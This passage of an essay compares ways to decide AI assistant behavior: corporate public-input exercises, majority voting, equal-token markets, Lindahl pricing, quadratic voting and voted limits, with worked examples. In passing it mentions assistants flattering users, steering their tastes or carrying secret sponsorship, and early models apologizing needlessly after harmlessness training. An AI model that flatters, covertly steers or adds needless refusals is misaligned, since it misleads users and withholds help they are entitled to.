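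The organizers also made many decisions that affected the outcome. They admitted only people who had recently discussed or read about generative AI, because many participants in a pilot without this filter sent in confused statements. They removed or merged statements, leaving 275, and then combined similar ones. Anthropic acknowledges that this last step may have understated majority opinion. Early versions of the models responded to "hey" by apologizing for earlier harmful answers, so the researchers gave less weight to the training data on harmlessness. No participant voted on that change, though it may have affected users more than most of the principles did.

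OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a similar exercise with a different kind of ballot. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts and ranked four possible answers to each. An AI model ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Disagreements were most common over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

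Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest, partly because participants had judged single answers and had not considered risks such as mass political persuasion. That concern is reasonable, but the reviewers' power to reject changes made the exercise a consultation rather than a binding vote. OpenAI also did not check the final proposals with the participants. It says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in its chain of command, so the public has the least influence over the rules that customers also can't change.

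In both exercises, the company kept the final say, so it remains answerable for the result. Askell and colleagues credit Anthropic employees and external reviewers for Claude's current constitution and list several Claude models among its authors. According to Lawfare, whether outside reviewers will ever have real authority to amend the document is an open question.

Some critics want other bodies to make the decisions. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* argues that whether AI should help choose bombing targets is a question for legislatures, treaties and democratic publics, and should not depend on one chief executive's moral courage. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier 2026) suggests a People's AI Constitution Council. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent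 of AI companies and national governments. The assembly would mainly consider the speed of AI development, but a body like this could also give people who never use AI assistants a say in how the assistants behave.

### Where voting does no better

A majority cycle gives power to whoever sets the agenda. Boettke and Leeson describe a three-member city council that must choose between a park, a parking garage and a school for a vacant lot. The members' preferences form a cycle, so the option that enters the voting last always wins, and whoever decides the order of the votes decides what the city builds. In an exercise on AI behavior, an employee of the company organizing the exercise would probably set that order.

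Buchanan did not think cycles were much of a defect. He argued that shifting majorities keep any one group from ruling permanently and push people toward compromise. This is a good defense of parliaments, which can reverse their decisions, but it is weaker for a one-off survey whose results are used in training.

Markets can cycle too. Suppose four firms serve the 100 users, again with one variant each and the heavy users paying $30. Three firms start with permissive, earning $350 each, and one with balanced, earning $650. One of the three can earn $400 by switching to strict. The balanced firm then loses its strict customers and earns only $250, so it switches to permissive and earns $433. Nobody now offers balanced, so the strict firm can earn $650 by switching to it. The market then has three permissive firms and one balanced firm again. No arrangement of the four firms is stable, so customers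 would keep losing variants they had just begun to use.

Lack of information is a more serious problem for voters than for buyers. A buyer who spends an hour comparing assistants gets a better one, but studying a ballot question for an hour almost never changes the result. Economists call the resulting lack of effort *rational ignorance*. It gives an advantage to organized interests, such as a company that has a stake in one rule and the money to campaign on it.

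Voting also doesn't solve the problem of hidden attributes. If users mistake flattery for objectivity, voters who compare the same answers will probably make the same mistake. Small groups of randomly selected people who hear from experts could do better, because each member's vote counts for more and the organizers can pay them for their time.

If the 100 users vote, at least 60 of them don't get their favorite variant, whichever one wins. Hayek, as Boettke and Leeson present him, thought that democracy works only on matters where people can largely agree, and that using it for other matters discredits it. On that view, voting is a good way to prohibit assistants from helping with nerve gas, but it is a poor way to decide how many jokes they should tell.

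The losers may also refuse to comply. A person who dislikes a strict rule can download an open-weight model, remove its refusals and run it at home. The people most determined to misuse AI are the most likely to do this, while the nurse who wanted drug doses without warnings may be stuck with the rule.

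## Rules that combine markets and votes

Markets give more say to people with more money, and most voting rules don't account for how much people care about the result. Economists have designed rules to avoid both faults, often by giving everyone the same amount of artificial money to spend on outcomes.

### Equal budgets of artificial money

The simplest of these rules is an ordinary market in which everyone has the same budget, and its result is called *competitive equilibrium from equal incomes*. *Equity, envy, and efficiency* (Varian 1974) used it to show that an outcome can be both efficient and envy-free if people have convex preferences and always want more of everything. Everyone starts with an equal share of every good, then trades at equilibrium prices. As with Ana and Ben's equal budgets, everyone can afford everyone else's bundle, so nobody envies anyone.

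Equalizing real budgets would mean redistributing income, but an organization can hand out tokens that are worthless elsewhere. Babaioff, Nisan and Talgam-Cohen, in *Fair Allocation through Competitive Equilibrium from Generic Incomes*, give the example of two food banks that use an artificial currency to divide a donation. A hospital could use tokens to divide AI capacity it has already paid for.

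*The Efficient Allocation of Individuals to Positions* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) extended the idea to things that people can't split, such as places in a dormitory. People spend tokens on probabilities, such as a 50% chance of a place, and a lottery then gives each person one place.

The following numbers come from one of their examples, with assistants in place of jobs. A hospital has one license for each of three assistants, and three departments value them like this:

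| | Assistant A | Assistant B | Assistant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department 1 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Department 2 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Department 3 | 100 | 80 | 0 |

If the departments choose in random order, each has a one-in-three chance of getting each assistant, because they all rank the assistants the same way. The departments' average values are then 36.7, 36.7 and 60.

Now suppose that each department has one token, and that A costs 2 tokens, B costs 1 and C is free. Departments 1 and 2 each buy a 50% chance of A and take C otherwise, while department 3 buys B outright. The averages rise to 50, 50 and 80, so all three departments gain. The market does better than the random order because it takes into account how strongly each department prefers one assistant to another, not just how it ranks them.

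Hylland and Zeckhauser suggest asking people to score the options and letting a computer simulate the market. They found that people have reason to score honestly when enough of them take part. *A Pseudo-Market Approach to Allocation with Priorities* (He, Miralles and colleagues, 2018) proves a similar result for settings such as school choice, where some applicants have priority. *Hardness of Approximate Hylland-Zeckhauser Equilibria* (2026) suggests that organizations rarely use these markets because the equilibrium prices are so hard to compute.

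Equal tokens stop rich people from outbidding poor ones, but a department that depends on its assistant all day gets no more tokens than one that hardly uses it. Providers need real money to pay their engineers, so somebody still has to buy the capacity from them, and they still have market power and decide which variants exist.

The other conditions still fail. Hylland and Zeckhauser assume that people care only about their own assignment, which leaves out externalities. If some people know more than others, efficiency and freedom from envy may be incompatible, according to *Equity, envy and efficiency under asymmetric information*. Tokens don't stop an assistant from changing its users' tastes.

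### Personal prices for shared outcomes

A token market of this kind lets people have different assistants. It doesn't help when everyone has to live with the same behavior. For that case, Gul and Pesendorfer (2020), in *Lindahl Equilibrium as a Collective Choice Rule*, propose a market in which people buy probabilities of shared outcomes. Everyone gets one token, and each person faces their own Lindahl price for each outcome. In equilibrium, a single lottery over the outcomes meets two conditions:

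- Each person likes it at least as well as any other lottery they can afford, and no equally good lottery costs them less.
- No other lottery would bring the organizer more revenue at the same prices.

Suppose two people want assistants to give drug doses without warnings (behavior A) and one person wants warnings (behavior B). Each person's utility is 1 if they get the behavior they want, and 0 if they get the other one or if there is no agreement. The equilibrium prices are:

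| | Price of A | Price of B | What one token buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each supporter of A | 1.5 | 0 | A with probability 2/3 |
| The supporter of B | 0 | 3 | B with probability 1/3 |

The equilibrium lottery picks A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3. It costs each supporter of A 1.5 × 2/3 = 1 token and the supporter of B 3 × 1/3 = 1 token, so nobody can afford a higher chance of what they want. The organizer would collect 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 tokens for choosing A with certainty, 3 for choosing B with certainty, and 3 for any lottery between the two, so no other choice would bring in more.

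Majority rule would choose A with certainty. That can't happen here, because at any price the supporter of B can afford some chance of B and will buy it. Gul and Pesendorfer (2025), in *Pseudo Lindahl Equilibrium as a Collective Choice Rule*, prove that the result is unique whenever each person finds every outcome either ideal or no better than having no agreement. (In that version everyone's budgets add up to 1, so the prices in this example would be 0.5 and 1.)

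The two-thirds lottery is also the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximizes the product of everyone's gains over no agreement. If A has probability *q*, the product is *q* × *q* × (1 − *q*), which is 0.148 at *q* = 2/3, 0.125 for a coin toss and 0 for majority rule.

The market can have several equilibria. Gul and Pesendorfer's main theorem is that the equilibrium outcomes match a set of bargaining outcomes that always includes the Nash bargaining solution. In their example, Ann and Bob must divide a chocolate cake and a peanut butter cake. Ann likes both equally, but Bob is allergic to peanuts. Bob argues that they should get one cake each, with the chocolate one going to him. Ann replies that the peanut butter cake is no use to Bob, so she should get it and they should split the chocolate one. The rule allows both divisions and any in between.

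A good compromise can make the lottery unnecessary. Suppose a short warning is worth 0.8 to all three people. If the short warning has a price of 1 and each person's favorite behavior has a price of 1.25, everyone is content to buy the short warning with certainty. But there are other equilibria, including one that picks A with probability 7/12 and the short warning otherwise, so somebody would have to choose among them.

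This rule fixes more problems than equal budgets alone do. People who never use an assistant can also have tokens, so effects on them can count. An equilibrium always exists and is always efficient, judged by the preferences people have at the time. In an ordinary token market, externalities can make the equilibrium inefficient, and an equilibrium may not exist if people value some things more in combination.

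However, the model assumes that nobody finds any option worse than having no agreement. Someone who suffers from AI-assisted fraud might well prefer no assistants to permissive ones. The rule also gives small groups a small chance of getting what they want, however dangerous it is. If one person in a thousand wanted only an assistant that explains how to make nerve gas, and nobody else saw any value in it, that person could buy a 0.1% chance of it. Someone would have to remove such options before applying the rule.

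Finding the right prices is also difficult. *Public goods, social alternatives, and the Lindahl-VCG relationship* describes Lindahl prices as the work of a fictitious auctioneer who knows everyone's values and all costs. A real organizer would have to ask people for their values, and they could gain by lying. For example, if the organizer always picks Nash's solution and one supporter of A claims that the short warning is worth only 0.5, the result shifts to a 12% chance of A, which raises that person's true utility from 0.80 to 0.82. With many people, the free-rider problem makes honest answers even harder to get.

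The number of prices also grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no questions about behavior allow 1,024 combinations of answers, so 1,000 people would need over a million personal prices. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that their market may be too unwieldy when there are many alternatives. *Ordinal Lindahl Equilibrium for Voting* (2026) adapts the idea to ranked ballots, so people would at least not have to put numbers on their preferences.

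### What two thirds of a behavior could mean

An organizer could carry out the two-thirds lottery by drawing once and applying the result for a year. The supporter of B would then have a one-in-three chance of getting warnings all year, and would otherwise get none. Assistants could also leave out warnings for eight months and include them for four, but a nurse would have to remember which months were which. Drawing separately for each conversation would be worse for questions about drug doses, because two patients who asked the same question could get different safety information.

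Dividing time works better when little is at stake. *Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps* (2025) mentions a lecturer whose students vote on how to divide class time, and a team that mixes its lunch venues. Dividing time would probably also suit an assistant's default jokes or poems.

Another approach is to divide the rulebook, rather than the time, among groups of voters. *Nash Core in Multiwinner Election* (Goel, Jiang and Zhou, 2026) studies elections in which voters approve candidates for a committee. The candidates could be rules for an assistant. Each voter has one dollar, and the price of a place in dollars is the number of voters divided by the number of places. With 90 voters and three places, each place costs $30. If 60 voters approve one set of rules and 30 approve another, the larger group can afford two places and the smaller group one.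 Under majority voting, the larger group could take all three.

A result is stable if no group could use its own dollars to buy a set of rules that all its members like better. Maximizing the product of voters' satisfaction doesn't always achieve this, because each rule can be adopted only once. For example, suppose three voters fill three places and can adopt rules in part. Voters 1 and 2 both approve one rule, and each also approves one of their own, while voter 3 approves two other rules. The product is highest when voter 3's rules get one and a third places, but voter 3's dollar pays for only one. Goel and colleagues correct this by discounting popular rules, so that supporters have enough money left for their other choices.

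If the committee must adopt each rule fully or not at all, it is not known whether a stable choice always exists. Goel and colleagues prove that one always exists with up to eight voters of equal weight. For AI behavior, the winning rules would also have to be compatible, since an assistant can't both include and omit the same warning.

### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting lets people buy extra votes on the questions they care about most. Casting *v* votes on one question costs *v*² credits, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. Each additional vote costs about 2*v* credits. If everyone thinks a vote has the same chance of deciding the result, people who keep buying until the next vote isn't worth its price will therefore buy votes in proportion to how much they care.

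In the earlier college-admissions example, 80 students would rather not read about the Pell Grant and 20 badly need to. Suppose each student has 100 credits to spend on several questions. If the 20 spend them all on whether the assistant should mention the grant, they cast 10 votes each, or 200 in total. If the other 80 spend 4 credits each on that question, they cast 2 votes each, or 160 in total, so the assistant mentions the grant.

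The formula also rewards coordination. One person who spends 100 credits on a question gets 10 votes, but 100 people who spend one credit each get 100 votes. Groups can therefore gain by trading votes across questions, and one person can gain by splitting credits among fake accounts. If people buy votes with real money, the rich regain their advantage. Giving everyone equal credits avoids this, but the result on one question then depends on what else is on the ballot, because people have less to spend on each question when several matter to them.

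Quadratic voting can account for harm to people who don't use assistants, if those people also get voting credits. It doesn't help voters notice hidden steering or flattery, and it counts whatever tastes their assistants have given them. It also still gives everyone the same result.

### Voted limits with a market inside them

Under another combined rule, people vote only on limits that every assistant must obey, and each person chooses freely within them. In the earlier example with 100 users, 40 like a strict assistant best, 35 a permissive one and 25 a balanced one. If a vote bans the permissive assistant and firms offer the other two, 65 people get their favorite and 35 get their second choice. If a vote instead makes every assistant balanced, only 25 people get their favorite.

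A majority may ban too much, because the 65 people who don't buy the permissive variant lose nothing by banning it. Suppose that variant is worth 1 unit more than the balanced one to each of the 35 who do buy it, and that each buyer's use of it does some harm, spread evenly over all 100 people.

- If each permissive user does 3 units of harm, everyone bears 1.05 units in total. Even the permissive users would be slightly better off with a ban.
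- If each does 0.5 units, everyone bears only 0.175. A ban would prevent 17.5 units of harm but cost the 35 users 35 units of value.

People voting in their own interest would pass the first ban unanimously and the second by 65 to 35. A two-thirds requirement would stop the second ban. Quadratic voting would also stop it if people cast votes in proportion to what they stand to gain or lose, because there would be about 11 votes in favor for every 29 against.

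Today's arrangement already has limits with choice inside them, such as OpenAI's root rules. The difference is in who decides:

| Decision | Present practice | Voted limits |
|---|---|---|
| What no assistant may do | Each provider for its own models, within the law | Everyone affected, or their elected representatives, for all providers |
| Which questions to ask | The company, if it consults the public | Voters or a body answerable to them |
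| Whether to accept the result | The company | Nobody, because a counting rule fixed in advance settles it |
| Behavior inside the limits | Providers, operators and users | Providers, operators and users |
| Whether an assistant complies | Mostly its provider | Independent testers who can see operators' instructions |
| When to change a limit | The provider | Voters or their representatives |

The row on accepting the result matters most. If a company can reject any result it dislikes, the public decides only when the company agrees. This has been the case in the public-input exercises so far. A legislature could set binding limits without a new kind of institution, though its members also vote on many other issues.

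One advantage of present practice is that limits differ between providers, so a researcher mistakenly refused by one company can try another. But an attacker can do the same, which is why limits that protect other people need to cover every provider.

The vote should therefore cover behavior that can seriously harm people other than the user, such as help with cyberattacks, and leave tone and length to the market. Many cases fall in between, as the disputes over nosy preferences show. Someone has to decide which questions go to a vote, and a court or a supermajority rule could restrain a majority that wants to vote on everything.

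Voted limits address externalities to the extent that anyone can enforce them against open-weight models that people run at home. They can also address part of the information problem, for instance by banning secret sponsorship, which users can't detect. Within the limits, people still have unequal budgets, users can still mistake flattery for advice, and assistants can still change their users' tastes. The limits could also increase large providers' market power, because those providers can spread the cost of compliance over more customers than small ones can.
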